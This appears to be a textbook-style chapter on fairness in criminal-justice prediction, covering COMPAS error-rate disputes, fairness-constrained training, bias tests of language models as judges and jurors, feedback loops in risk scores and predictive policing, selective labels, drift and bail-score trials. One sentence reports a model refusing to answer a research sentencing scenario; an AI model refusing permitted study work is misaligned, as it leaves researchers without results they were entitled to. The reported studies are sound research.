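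The full data showed a pattern that two cases alone could not establish. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The *false positive rate*, the share of people without a new charge whom the tool flags as high risk, was 23 percent for white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS more often labelled white defendants as low risk. The *false negative rate*, the share of people with a new charge whom the tool does not flag, was 48 percent for white defendants. Angwin and colleagues also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, even after controlling for criminal history, later offending, age and gender.

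The maker of COMPAS, equivant, replied that the tool met a different standard, *predictive parity*, which requires the precision of a high-risk label (its positive predictive value, or PPV) to be the same for each group. The company also found that the AUC was equal for the two groups.

Both sides can be right because the two standards conflict when groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people with a new arrest or charge. In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people each, the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

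| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of those, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged without a new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, three in five flags are right and the tool finds three in five of the people with a new arrest. But the second group has fewer wrong flags, spread over more people without a new arrest. If p is the base rate, the general formula is:

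FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by the share of people without a new arrest, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate, [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR). This is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for the second.

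No change to the tool can avoid the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect or useless. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent while still finding 60 percent of the people with a new arrest, the tool would need a PPV of 0.78 for that group. "High risk" would then mean a 78 percent chance of a new arrest for the first group and 60 percent for the other. If the PPV stayed at 0.6 and the false positive rate still fell to 17 percent, the tool would miss 74 percent of the people in the first group who have a new arrest.

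The choice between the standards depends partly on whose position one takes. Predictive parity matters to a judge, who wants to know how likely a high score is to be right. A defendant who would not reoffend is more concerned with the chance of getting a high score anyway. If the false positive rate is lower for white defendants, such a defendant who is not white has a real reason to complain, even if a high score is equally likely to be right regardless of race.

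ProPublica's data also contained an error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Barenstein, who found that the journalists had applied the two-year limit to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did. This kept too many reoffenders in the data and inflated the base rate. The error shouldn't affect the false positive rates much, since they depend only on people who didn't reoffend.

### When the base rates are wrong too

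Base rates are calculated from recorded arrests or charges rather than from all reoffending, which complicates the popular view that unequal false positive rates are a harmless by-product of different base rates. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) considered what would follow if white defendants in Broward County had actually reoffended as often as the records show for Black defendants. That would mean 12 percent of the white defendants had reoffended without it appearing in the records. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored these unrecorded reoffenders, the racial disparities were even larger than ProPublica had found.

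Suppose that in the invented group with a 30 percent base rate, 200 of the 700 people without a new arrest did offend, so that both groups offend at a rate of 50 percent. If the tool flagged these hidden offenders as often as anyone else without a new arrest, it flagged about 34 of them and missed 166. The group's false positive rate is still 17 percent. But the tool now misses 57 percent of the group's offenders, compared with 40 percent in the other group, and 71 percent of the people it flags are offenders, instead of 60 percent. The tool therefore also fails the maker's own test, because flagged people in the other group have a lower real risk of offending.

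Fogliato and colleagues explicitly assume that the two groups offend at equal rates. If hidden offenders were more common in the other group, as the 16-state figures suggest for some violent crimes, the correction would go in the opposite direction. Their analysis still shows that a fairly small amount of label bias can overturn a conclusion about fairness.

### Training a network to make equal errors

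*Equalized odds* is the standard closest to ProPublica's complaint. It requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If Y is the real outcome, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group, then for both y = 0 and y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = first group) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = second group)

Chatzistamatis, Tsekouras and colleagues (2026), in *A Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Model for Recidivism Prediction*, trained a neural network towards this standard, for gender rather than race. It is a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in small groups of neighbouring inputs. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty:

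L = L_error + α × (h_FPR² + h_FNR²)

The two h terms measure the gaps between men and women in false positives and false negatives, and α sets the weight of these gaps relative to accuracy. The formula leaves out a constant that doesn't affect training. The researchers raised α in steps until further increases barely reduced the gaps.

Without the penalty, the network wrongly predicted reoffending more often for women than for men in all the data. The penalty reduced the differences substantially, and in some tests no significant difference remained. It also made the network less accurate:

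| Data | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 75.5% | 67.9% |
| Greece, two outcomes | 70.1% and 73.5% | 67.1% and 68.9% |
| Portugal, two outcomes | 86.3% and 91.1% | 78.5% and 84.7% |

The Greek results are the most informative. The Portuguese data are synthetic, built from public statistics and the Greek records. In the Bulgarian data, the outcome is the authorities' assessment of each person's risk, so the network learns to reproduce those assessments. Fairness there means reproducing them equally well for men and women.

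The penalty also doesn't quite match the definition of equalized odds. As printed, h_FPR divides each group's false positives by the size of the whole group instead of by the number who did not reoffend. Suppose 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women reoffend, and the false positive rate is 20 percent for both. These rates meet the false-positive requirement of equalized odds, but 10 percent of all men and 14 percent of all women are false positives, so the penalty would push the network to change them.

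Chatzistamatis and colleagues then trained separate networks towards predictive parity and concluded that the two sets of results together support their method's fairness. This overstates the method's fairness, because the women in their data reoffend less often than the men, and by the formula above no network that makes errors can then fully meet both standards. A prison service would still have to choose which of the two networks to use.

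### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the usual objection to such penalties, that a less accurate tool releases more people who go on to commit crimes, is overstated. They give two reasons. Researchers can often find several models with about the same accuracy but different effects on each group, so some of the disparity may be removable without reducing accuracy. And if the outcome is biased, a model that predicts it less accurately may predict real offending just as well or better.

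Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained an ordinary logistic regression on ProPublica's data, defining high risk as a COMPAS score of six or more. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be in the high-risk group in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. They conclude that such models amplify the bias in their data. A cut-off alone can produce some of this increase. For example, if everyone in one group had a predicted probability of 55 percent and everyone in another had 45 percent, a cut-off of 50 percent would flag all of the first group and none of the second.

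Adjusting the model to satisfy *demographic parity*, which requires it to flag the same share of each group, reduced its accuracy by 31 percent for Black people and 4.5 percent for everyone else. Because the outcome was the COMPAS label, the drop seems to measure how far the adjusted model departs from COMPAS, not how many crimes it fails to predict.

A second comparison used records of who reoffended within two years. The number of people wrongly predicted to be high risk fell from 90 to 3, while the number wrongly predicted to be low risk rose from 231 to 421. The article uses "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently, but its explanation makes the direction of the errors clear. A model that wrongly flags only three people probably flags very few people overall, which makes demographic parity easy to achieve.

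Demographic parity, which means flagging equal shares of each group, clearly makes predictions less accurate when they are checked against recorded outcomes. The argument depends on how much of that loss is real. In the invented city of Greens and Blues, where both groups offend equally, a model that met demographic parity would be closer to the truth. The same could be true of a tool that predicts drug offences. But demographic parity is the right correction only if the groups offend at equal rates, and the evidence for violent crime doesn't settle whether they do.

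Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate a racial gap of 12 to 19 percent in the COMPAS data between otherwise similar people, and note that an earlier study found a gap of about 11 percent in how often courts held Black and white defendants before trial. They call this similarity a strong indication that biased arrests explain the gap in COMPAS. It is weak support, because courts rather than police decide whom to hold before trial, and two similar numbers can have different causes. They also describe their own gap in one place as a difference in risk scores and in another as a difference in recidivism. The article gives good reason to doubt the usual estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer, but it doesn't show that none is lost.

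### Changing one detail in a case

Bias is easier to test in a model that reads case descriptions, because a researcher can change one detail, such as the defendant's gender, and keep the rest of the case the same. If the detail is legally irrelevant, the predicted sentence should not change. This *counterfactual* test doesn't require knowing the right sentence, so it avoids the problem of undetected offending.

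Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran the largest such test. They started with 1,100 Chinese judgments and chose 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence, with 161 possible values between them. These covered the defendant and victim, the judge and lawyers, and procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial. Writing a version of each case for each value gave 177,100 descriptions. Legal experts excluded combinations where a detail could matter in law, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The researchers then had 16 language models act as judges, and measured three things:

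- *Inconsistency* is the share of cases in which changing a characteristic changes the model's output, in any direction.
- *Bias* is a systematic change in one direction, such as shorter sentences for women across many cases.
- *Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others.

A model can be biased even when its inaccuracy is balanced across groups. In Hu and colleagues' example, a court sentences both men and women to 150 months, while a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is biased against women, but its predictions are off by 50 months for both groups.

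To measure bias, they used a regression that compares versions of the same case:

ln(sentence + 1) = case effect + effect of the changed detail + error

The case effect absorbs everything the versions have in common. Because of the logarithm, the effect of a detail is roughly a percentage change. For example, an effect of −0.05 for female defendants would take about two months off a 40-month sentence. Each model had 96 such effects to test. With a 5 percent threshold, about five would look significant by chance, so the researchers checked whether each model had more significant effects than chance could explain.

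Fourteen of 15 models did with randomness at its lowest setting. Changing a detail altered the output in more than 15 percent of cases on average. When gender had a significant effect, models generally treated women more leniently. When household registration had a significant effect, they tended to give harsher sentences to people registered in rural areas. The defendant's wealth made a significant difference in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. The level of the court was among the characteristics with the most bias, possibly because higher courts handle more serious cases and the models had learned to associate those courts with long sentences.

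Counts of statistically significant effects measure how common the biases are, but not how many months they add to a sentence. With so many versions of each case, even a small effect can be significant. The models' ordinary errors were large, averaging 65 months and 219 percent of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100 percent, so the predicted sentences must often have been far too long.

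Hu and colleagues also found that more accurate models showed more bias. They attribute this to models learning to predict sentences from the patterns in real judgments, including unfair ones. The findings on women and rural defendants fit this explanation, because earlier studies had found the same tendencies in human decisions. A model trained to match past sentences has its own kind of label bias, because the recorded sentence may already include a penalty for being from the countryside.

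Randomness in the models' outputs could also explain some of the correlation between accuracy and measured bias. Models with more random outputs showed fewer significant biases, and Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide them. Such models would also tend to be less accurate. Court records cannot be the source of all the bias, because the models also reacted to details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation.

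Newer and larger models were no fairer in this sample. However, most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

### Models as jurors and sentencers

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as jurors in 500 invented American cases. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own and more lenient towards those with similar backgrounds.

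This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because Wu told the models to play people with particular ideologies. They may have been following instructions, and a model asked for a neutral opinion might behave differently. The effect of a defendant's statement is more informative. Adding an emotional statement meant to help the defendant left the verdict unchanged about 70 to 85 percent of the time, but made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Wu compares this to findings that human jurors can take such appeals as a sign of guilt.

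*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models with results from experiments on people. In one test, the defendant had embezzled money from patients and was either a doctor or a receptionist. People in an earlier study gave the higher-status defendant about eight more months in prison. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more, and ChatGPT 5 Instant gave two months more. ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the doctor slightly less, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer.

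Another test changed the university of an expert witness who said that the defendant was fit to stand trial. People rated a death sentence 1.5 points more likely on a ten-point scale when the expert came from the less prestigious university, while the models' ratings rose by only 0.1 to 0.6. But the models' ratings varied between runs, from 3 to 9 out of 10. With one short story for each effect and ten runs per version, this variation could easily hide a moderate bias or make one appear where there is none.

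### Compared with human judges

Human judges are not a neutral baseline. The 11 percent racial gap in pretrial detention that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite comes from decisions about people charged with felonies in US state courts. Hu and colleagues cite research that found Chinese courts gave harsher sentences to migrants from rural areas. Liu lists studies in which judges favoured members of their own ethnic group and numbers rolled on loaded dice affected the sentences people proposed. In another of these studies, Israeli parole boards ruled favourably in about 65 percent of cases just after a food break and in almost none just before the next one.

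Most of these figures can't be compared directly with the models' results. Researchers who study real courts can only compare different cases, which may differ in ways the records don't show. For example, the order of the Israeli hearings might not have been random, in which case hunger would explain less of the drop. Experiments avoid this problem, but they usually use short written stories instead of a trial.

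Hunger can't affect a language model's sentencing, but irrelevant details and chance still can. No study described here gave judges and models the same full case files with one detail changed, and a court would need that comparison before deciding that a model is fairer. The test would be much easier to run on models, because a researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times, while a judge who sees it twice will remember it. Using one model in every court also carries a risk that using many judges does not. Judges have different biases, some of which may cancel out across a court system, but a single model's bias would shift every court's sentences in the same direction.

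## How do predictions and decisions feed back into the records?

A biased prediction can affect later cases as well as the current one. Courts and police act on predictions, their actions create new records, and later models learn from those records. Through this *feedback loop*, a model can help produce records that seem to confirm its predictions.

### One person's record

Suppose police arrest Ana and Ben for shoplifting. Their records are almost the same, but Ana's risk score is just above the cut-off for detention and Ben's is just below it. Ana spends three weeks in jail, loses her job and pleads guilty to get out. Ben goes home, and the prosecutor drops the charge. When police arrest them both again a year later, Ana has a conviction and no job, so their scores are much further apart.

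Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, models this process as a series of assessments, each of which ends in "high risk" or "low risk". If p_i is the chance that assessment i ends in "high risk", the update rule is:

p_i = γ_i × p_{i−1} + (1 − γ_i) × X_{i−1},  with γ_i = i / (i + 1)

X is 1 if the last result was "high risk" and 0 if it was "low risk". Everyone starts with a chance of 1/2. For the second assessment γ is 2/3, so a "high risk" result moves the chance to 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, and a "low risk" result moves it to 1/3. After one more result, people fall into three equal groups:

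| First two results | Share of people | Chance of "high risk" next time |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| One of each | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both low | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Each new result counts for less than the one before, so each person's chance eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere. In the long run, the chances of people who started out identical are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, with a fifth below 20 percent and another fifth above 80 percent.

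Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. An urn holds one blue and one red ball, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Laufer also varied the number of added balls. If each draw adds ten, a single "high risk" result raises the chance of another from 50 to 92 percent, and most people end up near one extreme or the other. If each draw adds the equivalent of a tenth of a ball, the chance rises to only 52 percent, and most people stay near the middle. How far people diverge therefore depends on how much one result changes a person's later chances, which is assumed in the model rather than measured.

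The urn also leaves out what people do. Ana's chance of a "high risk" result would be the same whether she spent the year stealing or working. Some entries in real records also stop counting after a time. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, counts certain missed court dates for only two years. If a high score brought help with housing or addiction, that help could lower the next score.

### What makes a gap between groups grow

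Laufer (2020) warns that even an undetectable bias can grow into a visible difference between groups. The plain urn model doesn't produce this growth. If a person's chance is p, the next result is "high risk" with probability p, so the expected new chance is γp + (1 − γ)p, which equals p. Two groups that start at 40 and 60 percent therefore stay there on average, and the gap between them doesn't widen.

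The growing gap comes from an extra term in Laufer's earlier undergraduate thesis. Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, changed the rule to:

p_i = γ_i × p_{i−1} + ρR + (1 − γ_i − ρ) × X_{i−1}

R is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, and ρ is 0.01. At every assessment, the new term pulls Black defendants slightly towards a 100 percent chance of "high risk" and white defendants slightly towards a 0 percent chance. If both groups start at 50 percent, the average gap after n updates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percentage points after ten updates and 63 after 98. The formula stops working soon after that, because the weight on the latest result becomes negative.

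The extra term is hard to justify in this form. Laufer points out that tools don't use race directly and suggests that fixed traits such as age at first arrest could stand in for it. This is plausible, but a fixed trait would normally add the same number of points to each score, rather than an amount that accumulates from one score to the next. A milder assumption is that bias adds one percentage point to one group's chance of a "high risk" result each time, and that only the results carry forward. The gap in the underlying chance then grows to about 1.6 points after ten updates. Bias can still compound under this assumption, but much more slowly.

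Laufer also looked for compounding in real data, using 6,215 cases from 2011 that ended in conviction in a Philadelphia court. Among people with similar risk factors, each extra day of the maximum sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of new prison sentences, counted until two years after the minimum term. An extra year would correspond to about 47 more days. Among 1,473 people convicted only of one drug-dealing offence, each extra day was associated with 0.094 more days.

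These numbers don't prove that prison caused the later sentences. Judges may have known facts missing from the court summaries, such as a juvenile record, and given longer sentences to people who were more likely to return anyway. The regression also explained less than 1 percent of the variation in later sentences, so it is a poor guide to any individual's later sentence, although the average effect could still be real. The difference between Black and white defendants' later sentences was within the margin of error.

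Laufer cites a Michigan study that used the random assignment of judges and found that a prison sentence made later imprisonment more likely, but several other studies found little or no effect on offending. In one of them, people spent most of their later time in custody for breaking rules such as parole conditions. Closer supervision could produce that pattern without any increase in crime, because officers who check on someone more often will notice more violations.

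### Patrols and recorded crime

Places have records too. Predictive policing software uses past crimes to choose where officers should patrol, and officers then record the crimes they find there. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use from a national health survey and found it spread fairly evenly across the city. In the police data, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places. (Lum explains in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the data were really a version of the department's crime reports.)

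Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a widely sold system, on these records. PredPol models crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This first test involved no feedback because it used only old records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With those crimes added, the algorithm increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in the same places.

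The 20 percent is an assumption. In Mic's article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said it doesn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, which is essentially Lum and Isaac's point.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a feedback loop can arise even if officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. In their model, one officer visits area A or area B each day, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. If the areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a random proportion. If the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the officer eventually goes only to B.

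If the model starts with ten balls of each colour, B would take nearly 800 years to get two-thirds of the visits, according to a rough calculation that ignores chance. Real systems can shift much faster, because a city records many crimes a day and PredPol gives old ones less weight. Ensign and colleagues also ran a version in which old balls gradually disappear, using estimated drug crime rates for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols went to one area, although the correct split was 57 to 43.

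Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find, and to discard more of them in places with more patrols. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B:

| | Days there | Crimes found | Share kept | Crimes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (crime rate 10%) | 900 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| B (crime rate 11%) | 100 | 11 | 90% | 9.9 |

In the raw records, A looks eight times worse than B. After the correction, the crimes kept are in the correct ratio of 10 to 11. The correction is applied to the data, so a police department could use it without access to the software's internals.

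The correction depends on accurate records, though. Ensign and colleagues assume that the crimes officers find and the crimes residents report both match the true rates, and they say that the correction may fail otherwise. If officers in A make arrests for things that officers in B ignore, the correction will treat the difference in arrests as a difference in crime. Using only residents' reports would avoid the patrol loop but not the problem of unequal reporting. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá and found that the models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims report less.

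The main field evidence is more reassuring about arrests. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's model. Each day, officers were randomly given a map of 20 target areas made by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analyst's. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled with the algorithm's maps, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

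But this design can't detect a feedback loop that develops slowly. The two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions, so arrests or reports from an algorithm day were already on record when the analyst drew the next map. The analyst's maps are also not an unbiased baseline.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore and compared the PredPol software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight scenarios, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. Criticism of the software is therefore incomplete unless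 it compares PredPol with what police would do without it.

Neither this simulation nor Ensign and colleagues' urn model accounts for patrols preventing crime. If patrols prevent it, an area with more officers may have fewer crimes to record, which would weaken the feedback loop. In the Los Angeles trial, with average patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4 percent on algorithm days and 3.5 percent on analyst days, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the algorithm did better. Prevention probably matters more for burglaries, which victims report, than for drug possession, which police mostly have to find themselves.

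### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts can't observe what detained people would have done if released, just as police don't find crimes where they don't patrol. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. It affects both the training and testing of a model.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. A judge hears that 100 of them have made threats, which the data don't mention, and detains those 100. Of the 100 the judge releases, 10 are arrested again. If the judge had released the others too, 40 of them would have been arrested again. A model trained on the released defendants estimates a 10 percent risk of a new arrest for people with this record, when the real figure for all 200 is 25 percent. Testing won't reveal the mistake, because the test data also include only released people, and 10 percent is correct for them. If a court trusted the model and released all 200 defendants,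 it would expect 20 new arrests, but there would be 50.

The error can also go the other way. If judges nearly always detain people without a fixed address, the records can't show how many of them would have stayed out of trouble. If a model then recommends detaining them, the records will continue to lack this information. The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give extra weight to the released people who most resemble the detained ones, but that fails if hardly any such people were released. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard corrections often don't work even when the data contain everything the judge knew.

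Random assignment of cases to judges helps because it gives a strict judge and a lenient judge similar defendants. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use these differences in a method called contraction. In an invented example, each judge has 100 cases:

- *The lenient judge* releases 90 people, and 27 of them have a new arrest.
- *The strict judge* releases 60 people, and 15 of them have a new arrest.
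- *The model* starts with the lenient judge's 90 and detains the 30 with the highest scores. If 16 of those 30 had a new arrest, the remaining 60 account for 11.

The model therefore does better than the strict judge at the same release rate, with 11 new arrests instead of 15. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, so it provides no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions that tested a range of assumptions about such people. Label bias also remains, because the outcome is still an arrest.

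In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each racial group, including the people whom judges detained. The misconduct rate among people released by the most lenient judges is close to the rate for the whole group, so they extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from the release decisions rather than from differences in risk.

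### Records from different years

The records also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Khan and colleagues' Newark data cover twenty years. Over that long a period, legislators can rewrite laws, prosecutors can stop bringing certain charges and police can change whom they stop, so the same behaviour can lead to a different record.

In 2015, Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died from injuries sustained in Baltimore police custody. Semsar and colleagues report that the police pulled back after the protests that followed, and arrests fell while homicides and shootings rose. A model that measured risk by arrests could have indicated that the city was getting safer. In Philadelphia, Laufer (2020) notes, a sentencing commission changed its outcome measure from rearrests to new convictions after public opposition. Some people recorded as reoffenders would then be counted as non-reoffenders,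 though what they had done was the same.

This kind of change, called *drift*, makes a model less reliable as it gets older. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites research showing that feedback loops can cause drift, so a model may become outdated partly because people use it.

The usual test, which splits the data at random, can hide drift completely. Suppose a data set covers ten years, with equal numbers of people in each year. For people with a certain record, the chance of a new charge is 40 percent in the first eight years, then falls to 20 percent when prosecutors stop charging a minor offence. With a random split, the training and test sets both average 36 percent, so the model's predictions look accurate. The following year, it will still predict 36 percent when the real figure is 20. A researcher who trains on the first nine years and tests on the tenth will see the problem,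 because the model will predict about 38 percent and the outcome will be 20.

Future-charge prediction also needs a gap between the two sets. If the outcome is a new charge within two years, a model built in January 2016 can learn only from people whose two years had ended by then. Training on people booked in 2015 would use outcomes that nobody knew yet.

Charge classifiers also become outdated when the law changes. If a legislature creates a new offence, a classifier trained on older judgments can't predict it, and if the threshold for a serious theft changes, the classifier will keep applying the old one. The charge prediction scores described so far don't include a comparison between a random split and a split by date, so they don't show how much accuracy these models lose as they age.

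### Judgments drafted with AI

A new feedback loop may be starting in case texts. Charge classifiers and prison-term models are trained on published judgments, and some courts, including Shenzhen's, now use language models in criminal cases. If a model drafts the court's reasons, a judge signs them and the court publishes them, the draft can become training data for the next model. This is an inference from how the courts and data sets work, and researchers have not observed it.

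Such a loop could make test scores misleading. Judgments written by a similar model would be easier for a model to predict, so its score could rise even if it applied the law no better. The loop could also affect sentencing. Suppose judges working without a model would give an average of 12 months for an offence, but a model suggests 14. If judges accept 70 percent of its suggestions and decide the other cases independently, the new average is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 12 = 13.4 months. If the next model learns accurately from those judgments alone, it suggests 13.4 months, the one after that suggests about 13, and the error slowly disappears.

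The result is very different if every new model adds two months to what it learned, perhaps because it gives too much weight to the most serious cases. The suggestions then climb until they level off at 12 + 2 / 0.3, or nearly 19 months. As in Laufer's urn, the error grows only if something adds to it each time. If judges accepted every suggestion, the error would never level off.

Courts could make the loop easier to detect by marking which parts of a judgment a model drafted and keeping the model's original suggestion. Researchers could then leave those passages out of the training data, or test a model only on cases that judges decided without one. Unlabeled drafts will be much harder to separate once they are mixed in with other judgments.

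## What do judges and prosecutors do with the predictions?

Predictions feed back into the records only when officials act on them, and the effect grows the more often they do. If judges always follow a score, every error in it becomes an error in a decision. The best evidence on how judges use predictions comes from American bail and sentencing courts, where they mostly see simple risk scores.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

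The first randomised trial of a risk score in real criminal hearings ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Clerks calculated the scores for every case, but the judge got a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the age and criminal history behind them, and a recommendation. In both groups, the judge then chose between a signature bond, which releases a person on a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

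Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time. That figure makes the tool look more influential than it was. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 early cases, about 40 percent of the trial:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
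|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The judge agreed with the PSA roughly 70 percent of the time without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18.

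Selective labels make it harder to tell whether the decisions got better, since nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment offers a way around this problem. Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes work out as follows:

| Per 100 cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
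| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

The first row shows one kind of error, releasing someone who then got into trouble. The other kind is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Nobody can count those people, but random assignment means that both groups had about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge correctly released 0.7 more of them per 100 cases with the PSA, about 0.7 fewer must have been given cash bail unnecessarily. Adding the 1.1 fewer bad releases gives nearly two fewer errors per 100 cases, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the same logic to an updated version of the data and found no significant change in errors for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

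Judges would probably have made worse decisions if they had always followed the PSA. When its recommendation differed from the judge's decision, it was usually for cash bail, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it would have led to more unnecessary bail. When they gave the same inputs to Llama 3, now an old language model, its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

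Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found in the full trial that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the judge didn't. But the PSA didn't significantly change the share of all people who committed a new crime (28 percent with the PSA and 27 percent without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Imai and colleagues had found what they called only suggestive evidence in the early data that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

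Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the lack of effect. One is that the PSA didn't separate people well in Dane County, where those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail itself did little, which would limit how much even a perfect prediction could help. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, giving cash bail to 13 more people in every 100 would prevent less than one new crime (0.05 × 13 = 0.65).

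Earlier studies without random assignment had more promising results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 of them, which found that risk assessment tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50 percent to about 39 percent. The Dane County results are more convincing, because more than half of the earlier studies had a serious risk of bias and courts often introduce a tool along with other reforms.

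### Overrides in sentencing

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score came with a recommendation for diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. These people should be very similar apart from the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off shows its effect. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

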